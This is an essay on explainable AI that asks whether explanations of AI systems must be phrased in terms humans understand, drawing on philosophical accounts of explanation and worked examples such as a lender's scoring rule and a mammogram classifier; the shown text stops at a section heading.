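# Must an explanation of an AI system use terms that humans understand?

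## What the claim says and how it can be read

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. It exists largely because of machine learning, in which engineers choose a training procedure and data, and the procedure produces rules that the engineers did not write. Organisations use such systems to score borrowers and to predict whether a defendant on bail will commit another crime. Many people therefore have good reason to ask why a system gave a particular answer, and XAI researchers design methods for answering them.

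The comprehensible-terms claim, which many researchers hold, is that only an explanation phrased in terms humans understand can make an AI system more explainable. Explainability here means how far someone can explain a system to a given audience for a given purpose. The audience may be an expert, a layperson or another machine. The claim looks obviously true, and researchers usually write it into a definition without discussing it further.

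### Definitions that build the claim in

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". They adapted this from a dictionary definition of "interpret", adding the reference to a human, and acknowledged that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. Standards bodies and regulators use similar definitions. According to *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, an article from the French telecoms company Orange, the international standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. *What goes into an explanation?*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also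 draws on a dictionary, defining an explanation as the details or reasons that make something clear or easy to understand.

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions and derives its own from them. It defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to a person's understanding of some matter, in some context and with some goal. In its running example, Bob orders a coffee from a smart coffee machine, nothing happens, and he gives up. An app later tells him that the machine was still cleaning itself. The message is an explanation because it improves Bob's understanding of what went wrong.

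Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, treat the requirement as a design problem. To explain a complicated model, people usually build a simpler one to stand in for it, and they must choose which features the simpler model will use. Weld and Bansal call this set of features an explanation vocabulary, and they consider building it one of the field's key challenges. Single pixels don't work as a vocabulary for explaining an image-recognition program, because a single pixel means nothing to a user. LIME, a well-known method, uses patches of the image instead. People can recognise what is in the patches, but the software that cuts them out takes no account of how the program reaches its decision.

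In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) describe one aim of XAI as producing systems that use concepts we can understand. This is a stronger demand because it applies to the concepts the system uses, not only to the terms used to describe it.

Some definitions of explanation don't require terms that humans understand. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) tabulates definitions from a dozen sources, and a few of them don't mention humans. One defines explanation as assigning causal responsibility, and another as locally approximating a complex model with a second model. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over whether neural networks are explainable to people expecting different types of explanation. So anyone who claims that an explanation must use terms humans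 understand needs to argue for it, unless they are only stipulating a definition.

### Why a trained network has no such description

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. The input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the results before passing them on. The last layer's numbers are the answer. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training data. This process doesn't depend on whether a number in the middle of the chain matches anything people have a word for, so nobody should expect to find a label there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that networks are grown rather than built, with no human blueprint behind them. A researcher can read every weight exactly,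 recompute any output, and still not know how the network does its task. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws the same contrast between a structure that people can inspect and learned features that are hard to interpret. Weld and Bansal also point out that a complete trace of one prediction by a network with millions of nodes would be far too complex to follow. People therefore have to add a description in words afterwards, and they may get it wrong.

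### The argument in steps

Writers who include the claim in a definition seldom spell out the reasoning behind it. In the rough outline of that reasoning below, a representation is anything that stands for something else, such as a sentence, a formula, a diagram or a set of examples.

1. Something explains only if it improves understanding.
2. A representation improves a person's understanding only if the person comprehends its terms.
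3. The audience for an explanation of an AI system is human.
4. So only humanly comprehensible terms raise explainability.

The conclusion follows from the three premises if a system becomes more explainable only through explanations. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) supports this condition by arguing that a system is explainable to a group because the group has access to explanations.

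Step 1 states the understanding-based account of explanation, the view that something is an explanation because it produces or improves understanding. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld has built a definition on this view, and Bohlender and Köhl apply the idea to software. They propose that a representation explains a thing to a group if and only if processing it makes any representative member of the group understand that thing. In their example, a car navigation system sends the driver off the freeway and back on at the next opportunity because of an accident, which is recorded in the log of incoming traffic messages. An engineer who reads the log may well understand the detour. The average driver would not, so the log explains nothing to the driver, though a symbol on the map at the site of the accident might be enough. On an audience-independent account, a thing explains because of how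 it relates to the facts. Someone who holds such an account could reply that the log explains the detour no matter who reads it.

Leue and colleagues come close to asserting step 2. Two of their requirements for explainable systems are that the audience can comprehend how an explanation is presented and can interpret its content. They say that both must hold for the explanation to make any contribution to understanding, which rules out even a small gain from a half-understood explanation. They drew the requirements from earlier literature and tried them on two invented traffic scenarios, so no experiment supports this claim. Bohlender and Köhl's example of a deaf driver, to whom a spoken explanation explains nothing, is more persuasive. But the driver's problem is hearing, so the example shows only that people get nothing from what they cannot take in. If "terms" means vocabulary, step 2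 claims more than that.

Palacio and colleagues include the human audience of step 3 in their definition because understanding can be thought of as unique to humans. When a machine uses the output of an explanation method, they say, that output is part of a verification system and is no longer an explanation. Others accept the first two steps but do not limit the audience to humans. Bohlender and Köhl refer to "agents" throughout, and Leue and colleagues, whose list of terms mentions only humans, elsewhere allow that a system may be described to other systems. If machine audiences count, the argument does not establish its conclusion.

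### Three readings of "comprehensible"

How hard step 2 is to defend depends on what "comprehends its terms" means, and the phrase has at least three readings. On the strict reading, the terms must be words the audience already understands. On the middle reading, they must be terms it could learn. On the loose reading, they can be any representation, verbal or not, that the audience could take in. Authors switch between these readings without saying so. Palacio and colleagues first adopt the strict reading, requiring the explainer's terms and symbols to match those the recipient knows. A paragraph later they adopt the middle reading, saying that an explainer must properly introduce any unfamiliar notion the recipient needs.

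Read strictly, the claim has real content, but step 2 becomes very hard to believe, because people learn from textbooks that open with words they have never seen. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue against this reading in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so understanding machines will require neologisms, newly coined words for concepts that a machine uses or should learn. The strict reading is more plausible when the audience has no time to learn new terms. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that someone making a decision at a patient's bedside must understand an explanation quickly, whereas a scientist may be willing to spend hours on one.

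The textbook poses no problem for the middle reading, so step 2 is easier to defend on that reading. But "could" is vague, because the reading doesn't specify how long people may take to learn the terms or who may help them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish machine concepts that people might grasp with effort, translation or good explanations from concepts that people could never grasp. If there are none of the second kind, people could eventually learn every concept a network represents, and the claim would exclude none of them.

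With the loose reading, step 2 is nearly impossible to deny, since a person can hardly learn from something they never take in. This reading also fits practice best. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification, lists numeric, visual, textual, structured and example-based forms of explanation, along with tools for interactive exploration. Weld and Bansal suggest that an intelligible explanation may need to define new terms or combine language with patches of an image, which covers both the middle and loose readings. Under the loose reading, however, the claim is no longer about terms. The argument also depends more on step 3, because a computer can easily take in a file of raw weights, and only the stipulation that the audience is human keeps that file from counting as comprehensible.

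Step 1 is not about terms, so the choice among the three readings doesn't affect whether it is true. The main risk is that someone will argue for step 2 on a loose reading, which is easy to defend, and then draw the strict conclusion that explanations must be in plain words.

### Necessary, or enough?

The comprehensible-terms claim is that an explanation must use terms humans understand to make a system more explainable. The converse is a separate claim, that using such terms is enough. The converse is easy to refute, because a printout of every multiplication inside a network uses only terms that a schoolchild knows but does not help the reader understand the network.

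Weld and Bansal describe a worse failure. One system explains in English how it classified bird photographs, citing features such as a hooked yellow beak and a black back. Anyone can follow these explanations, but some mention details that are not in the picture. Weld and Bansal hold that a good explanation is both easy to understand and faithful to the true cause, and that these two goals almost always conflict. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) describes a similar tension between comprehensibility and completeness. People are not well placed to notice when an explanation is easy to understand but unfaithful. According to psychological research that Weld and Bansal cite, people prefer a simple explanation to a compound one even when the compound one is more probable, and merely hearing an explanation for a proposition makes them think it more likely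 to be true. For this sort of reason, Leue and colleagues list correctness as a separate requirement, and by the end of their paper they include it in the definition of explanation.

None of this counts against the necessity claim, since its defenders can agree that plain words often mislead. A counterexample would be a case in which someone came to understand a system better through terms they did not understand.

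### A lender's rule

An invented example helps separate these distinctions. A lender's model uses two facts about an applicant: *a*, the number of recent card applications, from 0 to 3, and *m*, the number of house moves, from 0 to 4. It refuses the loan when 2*a* + *m* is at least 6, which is true for 9 of the 20 possible combinations.

| | 0 moves | 1 move | 2 moves | 3 moves | 4 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
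| **0 applications** | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| **1 application** | accept | accept | accept | accept | refuse |
| **2 applications** | accept | accept | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| **3 applications** | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

One way to measure understanding is to test whether an explanation helps a person predict what the system will do. In the version that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe, the person sees an explanation and an input and has to say what the model will output, whether or not that output is a good one. If all 20 combinations count equally, someone who knows nothing and always guesses "accepted" is right in 11 of them, or 55%. Given the familiar label "three or more applications" for the people the lender refuses, they are right in 16, or 80%. A cut-off at two applications would get 17 right. No cut-off on applications alone can get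 all 20, because applicants with two applications may be accepted or refused depending on how often they have moved.

Suppose we then spell the rule out for the person: an applicant gets two points for each recent card application and one for each house move, and is refused at six points or more. The person is now right in all 20 cases. English has no single word for the applicants who meet this condition, but that doesn't matter much, because ordinary words can describe it.

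The same rule can show how the three readings differ. Suppose the lender's staff call such applicants "flurried". The word is useless to a newcomer, so it fails the strict test, but anyone can learn it in a minute from the long version and then use it in place of that version. The table is a third route, because a person can use its headings to look up every answer without having the rule in words. Plain words alone are not enough. The sentence "the lender refuses people who have never moved house" is clear, but a person who believes it is right in 9 of 20 cases, which is worse than guessing.

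Hewitt and colleagues accept the distinction when they answer the objection that existing words are sufficient. They grant that a natural-language description may be possible for any concept, but say it might be long and cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and could not go on to make "houseboat" or "courthouse". This concession considerably weakens the claim in their title, but the length of a description still matters. The lender's rule has two inputs and fits in a sentence. A rule with ten thousand inputs might fill a shelf of books, and no applicant or loan officer could use it, even though every word was familiar. Cappelen and Dever describe a harder possibility, which they call alien content, where a system picks out a category that human language has no word for and cannot express in a phrase of any length.

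## The account of explanation as whatever improves understanding

Step 1 of the argument is that something explains only if it improves understanding. Philosophers developed this idea mainly for physics and mathematics. Their versions are more precise than those in the XAI literature, and much of what follows about vocabulary depends on the exact wording.

### Friedman's demand and Achinstein's speech act

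Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, starts from the fact that water turns to steam when heated. Water consists of molecules in constant motion, and forces between them hold them together until heat gives them enough energy to fly apart. Friedman wanted to know why learning this helps people understand the steam. He complained that philosophers with precise theories of explanation had said little about understanding, and that those who discussed it at length were vague about what produces it. He wanted a theory of explanation to identify "what it is about the explanation relation that produces understanding". The philosopher Wesley Salmon later called the article a "seminal contribution".

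Friedman's demand is weaker than step 1. A philosopher can meet it by defining explanation without mentioning understanding, and then showing why people who have an explanation tend to understand. Friedman's own account does roughly this. Before the molecular theory of gases, scientists had to accept several separate facts: how the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas are related, how fast gases diffuse, and how much heat they absorb. All of these follow from the laws of mechanics applied to molecules, and so do the orbits of the planets. On Friedman's definition, roughly, a law explains one of its consequences if accepting the law reduces the number of independent laws that scientists have to take as given. The definition doesn't mention understanding, but Friedman then adds that a world with fewer independent phenomena is easier to comprehend. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) also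 keep the two notions apart, arguing that understanding always involves someone who understands.

Friedman also argues against an older view related to the strict reading, which he finds in the physicist P. W. Bridgman, that an explanation reduces something unfamiliar to something familiar. Physicists explain the bending of light, which everyone has seen, by the behaviour of electromagnetic waves, which is much less familiar. And people can be familiar with a refrigerator for years without understanding it. Friedman is talking about familiar phenomena, not familiar words, but a theory that explains things by unfamiliar entities will usually need unfamiliar terms for them.

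Peter Achinstein came closer to step 1 by treating explaining as an act that one person performs for another. According to Gaszczyk's summary in *Helping others to understand*, to explain a phenomenon is to communicate something about it with the intention of making it understandable to an audience. On this summary, the speaker must understand the phenomenon but the audience doesn't have to end up understanding it, so a lecturer may have explained something even if none of the students understood it.

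### Wilkenfeld's definition

In 2014 Daniel Wilkenfeld made success part of the definition. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos (2019), in *Functional explanation in mathematics*, reproduce it in full. It says that a person explains a proposition to an audience if and only if all of the following hold:

- The person produces a representation.
- The audience has "properly internalized" the representation.
- The representation thereby causes the audience to understand the proposition better.
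- The content of that understanding is similar to the representation.
- The person intends to explain, or to cause understanding, by producing it.

A chemist might hand out a pill that makes anyone who swallows it understand why the lender in the earlier example refused them. The chemist intends to improve their understanding and succeeds. But the pill doesn't represent anything, so there is nothing for the new understanding to resemble. A blow to the head that jolts someone into understanding fails as an explanation for the same reasons, and usually nobody intended it to explain anything.

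Both cases are easily changed so that they nearly pass. The chemist could encode the lender's rule in the pill's molecules, and the body could somehow decode it into memory. Or the blow could come from a heavy book that contains the rule, swung by someone who knows that this will work. In both versions there is a representation, the understanding matches it, and the explainer intended the effect. Only the condition on internalisation can exclude them. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos take that condition to mean that the audience must reach understanding in the normal manner, with some cognitive effort, and they give a conjuror's spell as an example of what it excludes.

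Effort seems to be the wrong requirement. Gaszczyk repeats an example from the philosopher Stephen Grimm, in which someone asks why you are late for work and you answer "Traffic". They understand with hardly any effort, yet you have surely explained your lateness. "In the normal manner" is a better criterion, though it doesn't specify what counts as normal.

This matters for step 2, the premise that a representation improves a person's understanding only if the person comprehends its terms. The encoded pill looks like a counterexample, because it improves someone's understanding of the lender's system through a molecular code that they cannot read. A defender of the comprehensible-terms claim can reasonably answer that the pill doesn't count because nobody internalised the code properly. But if "properly" just means "by comprehending the terms", step 2 is true by definition, and someone who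 doubts the claim has no new reason to accept it. Nobody can make such a pill, but the same question would arise for any real technique that improved understanding by an unusual route.

A diagram does not raise this difficulty. The lender's table of 20 combinations is a representation that a person can understand by reading along the rows, and their understanding then has much the same content as the table. If the lender made the table to give people that understanding, the lender has explained the rule.

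A lecture in Finnish is hard to classify if the listener knows no Finnish. The lecturer produces a representation and intends to explain, but the listener takes nothing in, so the lecture seems to fail. However, "when properly internalized" could mean that the lecture would improve her understanding if she internalised it, which may well be true. Wilkenfeld rules this reading out for acts of explaining, which count only if they result in understanding. On Achinstein's account, as Gaszczyk summarises it, a lecturer who hadn't noticed that the listener knew no Finnish would still be explaining.

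The Finnish lecture also helps show why the definition mentions similar content. Suppose the bored listener daydreams and works out something about the lender by herself. The lecture helped cause this, but if the lecturer was talking about something else, the contents don't match and the lecture explained nothing to her. If by luck she worked out exactly what the lecturer was saying, the contents do match, and again only the condition on internalisation excludes the case.

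The condition on intention has the least to do with vocabulary, and it fits software badly. Gaszczyk describes a teacher who reads a textbook aloud without understanding it. The class may learn from this, but Gaszczyk says the teacher is arguably not performing an act of explaining. A navigation system's traffic log is similar, since the program that writes an entry presumably doesn't intend to explain a detour. Bohlender and Köhl leave intention out when they adapt the idea to software, which seems to lose little of interest.

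The definition does not require the representation to be true. According to Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, whether an explanation can be false depends on whether people can understand something while holding false beliefs about it. Gaszczyk thinks they can, and argues that an expert who tells children a simplified, partly false story about evolution may be explaining it properly.

### What the definition implies about words

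Wilkenfeld's definition requires a representation, but this need not contain words and could be a gesture, a graph or a working model. The definition also doesn't require the audience to know the representation's terms beforehand. So the definition alone doesn't imply the strict reading of the comprehensible-terms claim, on which an explanation must use words the audience already understands.

The definition does support the loose reading, on which an explanation must use some representation the audience could take in. If the understanding must be similar in content to the representation, the audience must be able to form an understanding with similar content. Suppose a network sorts images by a category that no human could represent, in words or in any other way. A perfect specification of that category would explain nothing to any human, because no human could form an understanding similar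 to it.

How much this excludes depends on how much similarity is required. A child who hears a simplified story of evolution learns something only loosely like the theory taught at university, yet Gaszczyk would say that the child has gained some understanding. If rough similarity is enough, people could receive explanations that capture most, but not all, of a machine's category. Similar content can also take different forms. Someone can read the lender's rule as algebra and remember it as a sentence about card applications and house moves.

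Words may still help. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos expect a proof that combines pictures with text to explain better than one with pictures alone. An earlier experiment they mention fits this expectation. Both research mathematicians and undergraduates found a purely visual argument more persuasive when text described the picture, although the text added no further content. This is only indirect evidence, because being persuaded is different from understanding.

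### Memory and explanatory proofs

Mathematicians often say that some proofs explain why a theorem is true while others only show that it is. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos give two proofs that the digit 7 appears 50,000 times in a list of the whole numbers from 1 to 99,999. One counts upwards: 20 sevens in the first hundred numbers, 300 in the first thousand, 4,000 in the first ten thousand, and so on. The other adds 0 to the list and writes every number with five digits, so that 306 becomes 00306. The list then contains every five-digit string exactly once, so each of the ten digits makes up a tenth of its 500,000 digits, or 50,000. The philosopher Marc Lange considers only the second proof explanatory, though both use terms that most readers already know.

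Philosophers have proposed several criteria for telling such proofs apart. Mark Steiner holds that an explanatory proof depends on a property that characterises something mentioned in the theorem. Philip Kitcher holds that an explanation brings many facts under a few patterns of argument. Lange holds that an explanatory proof uses a feature of the problem, such as a symmetry, that also stands out in the result. Critics have found counterexamples to each criterion. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos argue, based on how human memory works, that all three criteria pick out things that help people understand.

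Working memory, where conscious thought takes place, holds about seven items at most and loses them within 30 seconds unless the person rehearses them. Long-term memory has no practical limit. People get around the limits of working memory with schemas, organised bodies of knowledge that they can handle as a single item. For example, the telephone number 01123 581321 is hard to keep in mind while doing something else, but becomes easy once a person notices that its digits are the start of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. On this theory, a person understands something when they have stored a sufficiently well-organised schema of it.

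Steiner's characterising property appears in both the theorem and the proof, so it helps readers retrieve the right schema. Lange's feature draws readers' attention to the part of the problem that matters and helps them connect it with what they know. Kitcher's unification merges schemas that readers had stored separately. All three therefore make understanding more likely, and Inglis and Mejía-Ramos conclude that these features are typical of explanatory proofs but do not define them. This is a plausibility argument from a deliberately simplified model of the mind. They suggest testing it by having mathematicians generate random numbers while reading a proof. If the account is right, the extra mental load should make them rate the proof as less explanatory.

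The theory also gives the strict reading some support. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos say it is harder for a proof to explain anything to a reader who is unfamiliar with a property it depends on. A familiar term can let a person handle many details as one item, as "Fibonacci" does in the telephone example. But the difficulty is a matter of degree, and a reader who builds the missing schema can go on to understand the proof, so the same reasoning also supports teaching people new terms.

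D’Alessandro and Lehet, in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, agree that explanations are whatever produces the right kind of understanding, but they reject the schema theory. One of their counterexamples, which they take from Lange, concerns the number keys 1 to 9 on a calculator. Take any row, column or main diagonal, type its three digits, and then type them again in reverse order. The row 1, 2, 3 gives 123321. There are 16 such numbers, and 37 divides them all. The reason is that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so they have the form *a*, *a* + *d*, *a* + 2*d*. Working out the value of the six-digit number then gives

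1221 × (91*a* + 10*d*), where 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37.

D'Alessandro and Lehet consider this a good explanation, although the reader finishes it knowing almost nothing else about these numbers. So a person can grasp an explanation without a rich schema.

Their other example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer, drawing on a century of detailed knowledge about graphs. The proof checks a huge number of cases, and the graph theorist Paul Seymour still wanted to know the "real" reason the theorem is true. Mathematicians had plenty of well-organised knowledge about the theorem but no explanation of it.

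The four-colour case is the stronger of the two counterexamples, because defenders of schemas have a reply to the other one. They can say that the calculator proof does give readers one small, well-organised piece of knowledge. D'Alessandro and Lehet answer that someone could invent a tiny schema of this sort for any proof.

They propose instead that a proof explains when it meets an explanatory objective, a demand for a certain kind of insight. People may want to see how a result fits into a larger picture, grasp it intuitively, find out what depends on what, or account for something surprising. The calculator proof accounts for a surprise. The four-colour proof meets none of these objectives, even though specialists know the terms it uses, so comprehensible terms are again not enough. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) makes a similar claim about AI, that the kind of understanding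 an explanation aims at depends on the explainer's goal and the situation. On the objectives view, a person must still grasp the explanation and recognise that it meets the objective, so the loose reading holds here too.

### Must anyone actually understand?

D'Alessandro and Lehet object that the schema theory implies a proof stops being explanatory for readers once they have mastered it, because it can no longer add to their schemas. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos had already suggested that experts who call an elementary proof explanatory are thinking of what it would do for a novice. This reply makes explanation depend on the understanding a proof could produce rather than the understanding it does produce. D'Alessandro and Lehet do not choose between the two, saying that an explanation may be information that "could, typically would, or actually does" produce understanding.

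Suppose the lender's engineer writes the rule on a sheet of paper and locks it in a drawer. If an explanation must actually produce understanding, the rule on the sheet is not an explanation until someone reads it, which sounds odd. Wilkenfeld avoids this problem by holding acts of explaining and their content to different standards. An act of explaining must produce understanding to succeed, but content is an explanation if someone could have used it in a successful act.

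Now suppose the engineer wrote the sheet using forty concepts she had invented and died before teaching them to anyone. Someone might work them out in a few years. By the standard of possible understanding, the sheet in the drawer is already an explanation, though no living person understands it. This conflicts with the strict reading but fits the middle one, which requires only terms that the audience could learn. If "could" covers any possible mind, the standard also admits explanations that no human will ever follow, unless we assume that the audience is human.

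Possible understanding seems a better standard for explainability than actual understanding, because explainability concerns how far someone *can* explain a system. Ordinary judgements about explanation, however, favour actual understanding. In *Explanatory anti-psychologism overturned by lay and scientific case classifications*, Waskan, Harmon and colleagues (2014) gave people stories about a scientist who models bursts of gamma rays from a distant galaxy. In one version, the scientist comes to understand the bursts through the model. In another, nobody understands them yet, but a competent scientist could by examining the model. In a third, the model predicts well but is too complex for anyone to understand. Participants agreed more strongly that the model was an explanation when someone actually understood the bursts, and later experiments found the same pattern among scientists and laypeople.

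Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, in *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, point out a weakness in the later stories. Whenever the scientist understood, he had also found high-level patterns in the simulation, so participants may have been responding to the patterns. Their own experiments keep the information the same and use an effect that psychologists had already found in judgements about intention and knowledge. If a businessman hears that a plan will have a side effect and goes ahead anyway, people are more likely to say that he knew about the side effect when it is harmful than when it is beneficial. They found the same asymmetry in judgements about whether someone understood and whether someone had explained. When they stated how much the speaker and audience understood, the asymmetry in judgements about explaining disappeared. People therefore seem to decide whether someone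 has explained partly by deciding who understood.

This is good evidence about how people classify conversations, but weaker evidence about the sheet in the drawer, where no conversation has taken place. Carl Hempel would have questioned whether it was relevant at all, since he held in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* that analysing scientific explanation is a different task from writing a dictionary entry for "explain".

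### Circularity, audiences and psychology

Many people would say that understanding why something happened means grasping an explanation of it. If so, the understanding-based account is circular, because it defines an explanation as something that helps people grasp explanations. Defenders need a definition of understanding that doesn't mention explanation, and several exist. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos use one based on well-connected knowledge. Rancourt (2016), in *Understanding and Its Role in Inquiry*, defines understanding a subject as the ability to find the relevant information and use it to answer questions, and argues that explanation depends on understanding, not the other way round. D’Alessandro and Lehet avoid the circle by listing features that explanatory objectives tend to share. They accept that no single feature unites these objectives, and a critic can still ask why the listed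 features belong there.

Another objection is that the account makes explanation relative to audiences, so that the same document explains a detour to an engineer but not to a driver. Friedman answered part of this by pointing out that a notion can be psychological without varying from person to person as taste does. For example, if certain evidence makes a belief rational, it presumably does so for anyone. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos add that people remember different things but share the same basic kind of memory, so we should expect both disagreement and a good deal of consensus.

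D'Alessandro and Lehet cite a study in which 38 mathematicians made 760 comparisons among nine proofs of one simple statement. The agreement between halves of the group was 0.947, where 1 would be perfect. But mathematicians have had similar training, while the audiences for an explanation of an AI system may have very little in common. What counts as an explanation of an AI system therefore still depends on the audience. Most XAI researchers would probably accept this, since they already expect to explain the same system differently to different people.

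The charge of psychologism is that the account confuses facts about minds with facts about why things happen. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), philosophers have been reluctant to use findings from psychology in their theories of explanation, although psychologists have borrowed much from philosophers. D'Alessandro and Lehet reply that calling a theory psychologistic does not refute it. On one reading, David Hume held that causation itself partly consists in how certain events lead the mind from one idea to another, and that theory isn't a simple blunder, even if one rejects it. They also distinguish understanding from the feeling of understanding, which may well be unreliable. Their account is about what a person has actually grasped.

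The study of mathematicians also provides some positive evidence for this account. Two of the nine proofs contained essentially the same algebra, one in ordinary prose and the other as an unwieldy two-column list of steps. The mathematicians rated the prose version the most explanatory of the nine and the list much lower. If a proof explains only because of how its steps relate to the theorem, the two should have been rated equally. A defender of an audience-independent account can reply that both versions contain the same explanation and that the list presents it badly. On that view, unfamiliar terms would also be a fault in the presentation, and an explanation could be complete before anyone made it comprehensible.

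## Accounts on which a thing can explain though nobody understands it

Anyone who doubts step 1, that something explains only if it improves understanding, can try to define explanation without mentioning an audience, as Carl Hempel and Wesley Salmon both did. According to *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019), they regarded understanding as a by-product of explanation, which psychologists could study once philosophers had worked out what an explanation is.

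### Laws and causes

Hempel, at first with Paul Oppenheim, held that an explanation is an argument. Its premises state one or more laws and some particular facts, and its conclusion states what happened. The premises must be true, and the conclusion must follow from them but not from the facts alone. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, give the example of a steel ball that moves across a table. The law is that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals, and the fact is that someone has brought a magnet close. Hempel later added a version for statistical laws, in which the premises make the event highly probable.

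The lender's rule fits this pattern, if we let it count as a law. An applicant with two card applications and three house moves has seven points, and the lender refuses anyone with six or more, so the refusal follows. Hempel's conditions don't require anyone to be able to follow the derivation, so a derivation a million lines long could also meet them.

For Salmon, to explain an event is to show how it fits into the causal structure of the world. Noise cancellation, for example, happens because one sound wave meets another that is its mirror image. Salmon also thought it natural to say that the moon's gravity explains the tides, although gravity is a physical force rather than a sentence. Carl Craver has developed this idea furthest. Wright (2012), in *Mechanistic explanation without the ontic conception*, quotes Craver's list of what explains a car accident, which includes the ice on the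 road, the whiskey and the severed brake cables. Craver calls these the objective explanation and calls descriptions of them explanatory texts. In *The ontic account of scientific explanation*, he argues that to say when an explanation succeeds, philosophers must consider which structures in the world do the explaining as well as how they are represented.

Hempel's explanations therefore have terms, though nobody needs to know them, while Craver's objective explanations have none, because they are things in the world, such as a brake cable, rather than statements.

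On either view, a network's output could have a complete explanation that no one can follow. For Hempel, the weights and the rules of arithmetic would be the laws, the input numbers would be the facts, and the output would follow by calculation. For Craver, the electrical events in the computer would explain the output, and a full trace of the computation would be an explanatory text about those events.

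### The mammogram classifier

Erasmus and colleagues apply this reasoning to a real system, an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in clinical use it agreed with the experts' category 90% of the time. Erasmus and colleagues would explain why it put a mammogram in a particular category by listing the weights, the connections between nodes, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that the network assigns each image to the most probable category. The classification follows from these by deduction, as Hempel required.

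They also sketch three other kinds of explanation. A statistical explanation accounts for the classifier's accuracy by describing its training and data. A causal explanation in Salmon's style traces signals from node to node. A mechanistic explanation, of the kind Craver and others describe, identifies the system's parts and what each does, and it can stop at nodes and layers without describing the circuits.

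Machine learning researchers often say that as networks become more complex and accurate, they become less explainable. Erasmus and colleagues argue that the networks only become harder to understand. If a deduction from a law explains how a steel ball moves, we can replace that law with several more detailed laws that together imply it. The argument is then longer and harder to follow, but the conclusion still follows from true laws, so it is still an explanation. The same goes for explanations that describe a mechanism, because a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. They conclude that making an explanation more complex doesn't make the thing it explains any less explainable, which they call the indefeasibility thesis.

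The thesis does seem to follow from accounts that don't mention a reader. For the same reason, it gives someone who holds the understanding-based account little reason to change their mind, since they can say that a derivation stops explaining once nobody can follow it. Erasmus and colleagues' second argument starts from the view, held by many philosophers, that people understand something only if they have an explanation of it and meet some further condition, such as grasping it. This view leaves open that people can explain something without understanding it. The logic is correct, but Wilkenfeld, for one, doesn't need to infer from this view that explanation requires understanding, because Wilkenfeld's definition of explanation already includes it.

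Erasmus and colleagues don't go as far as Craver. If a network were its own explanation, every network would be explainable as soon as it existed, and they say people who call for explainable AI aren't asking for that. But a radiologist who asked why the classifier called a mammogram dense, and got a list of millions of weights, could make much the same complaint about their own example.

### Interpretation as a separate task

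They reply to the radiologist that the list needs interpreting, by which they mean turning it into another explanation that is easier to understand. On this view, interpretation requires comprehensible terms, but an explanation in incomprehensible terms is still an explanation.

They classify interpretations in three ways, first by how much of the explanation changes. A *total* interpretation changes every part, including the statement of what is being explained. Suppose an explanation concludes that a variable *v* is relevant to how the network classifies tissue, and a researcher finds that *v* stands for tissue that looks white on the X-ray. Replacing *v* with "radiologically white tissue" throughout gives a new explanation with a new conclusion. A *partial* interpretation keeps the conclusion and changes how people reach it. For example, a mathematician might find a short deduction to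 replace a computer-assisted proof.

Interpretations also differ in how many cases they cover. A *local* interpretation covers only some of the original's cases. For example, Newton's law of gravitation explains the forces between all pairs of planets, while a version restricted to the Earth explains only the forces between the Earth and the other planets. A *global* interpretation covers the whole system. Researchers can make one by training a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, to imitate a network on all its inputs.

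The last distinction is how closely the new explanation matches the old one. An *approximate* interpretation gives similar answers, such as a simple formula that roughly identifies which pixels led the network to call one mammogram dense. An *isomorphic* interpretation has the same structure in a form the reader may know better. A decision tree can match a network to any desired degree of closeness, and Erasmus and colleagues say that such a tree in a way goes beyond approximation. In practice, these trees tend to be very large. Even an exact match does not guarantee understanding, since someone can understand an English sentence but not its translation.

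An interpretation can be of several kinds at once. "The lender refuses anyone with two or more card applications and accepts everyone else" is global and approximate, because it covers all 20 combinations and is correct for 17 of them. "Among people who have never moved house, the lender refuses only those with three applications" is local and exact.

Only the example of *v* is mainly about vocabulary. The other interpretations help by covering fewer cases, shortening the argument or changing its form. The list of weights is hard to understand partly because nobody has words for what the weights do, but it would be too long to follow in any words. Erasmus and colleagues also leave open what makes an explanation understandable, saying that it depends on the user. So they move the demand for comprehensible terms from explanation to interpretation, but they don't show that interpretation always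 needs familiar words.

### Do networks have true explanations?

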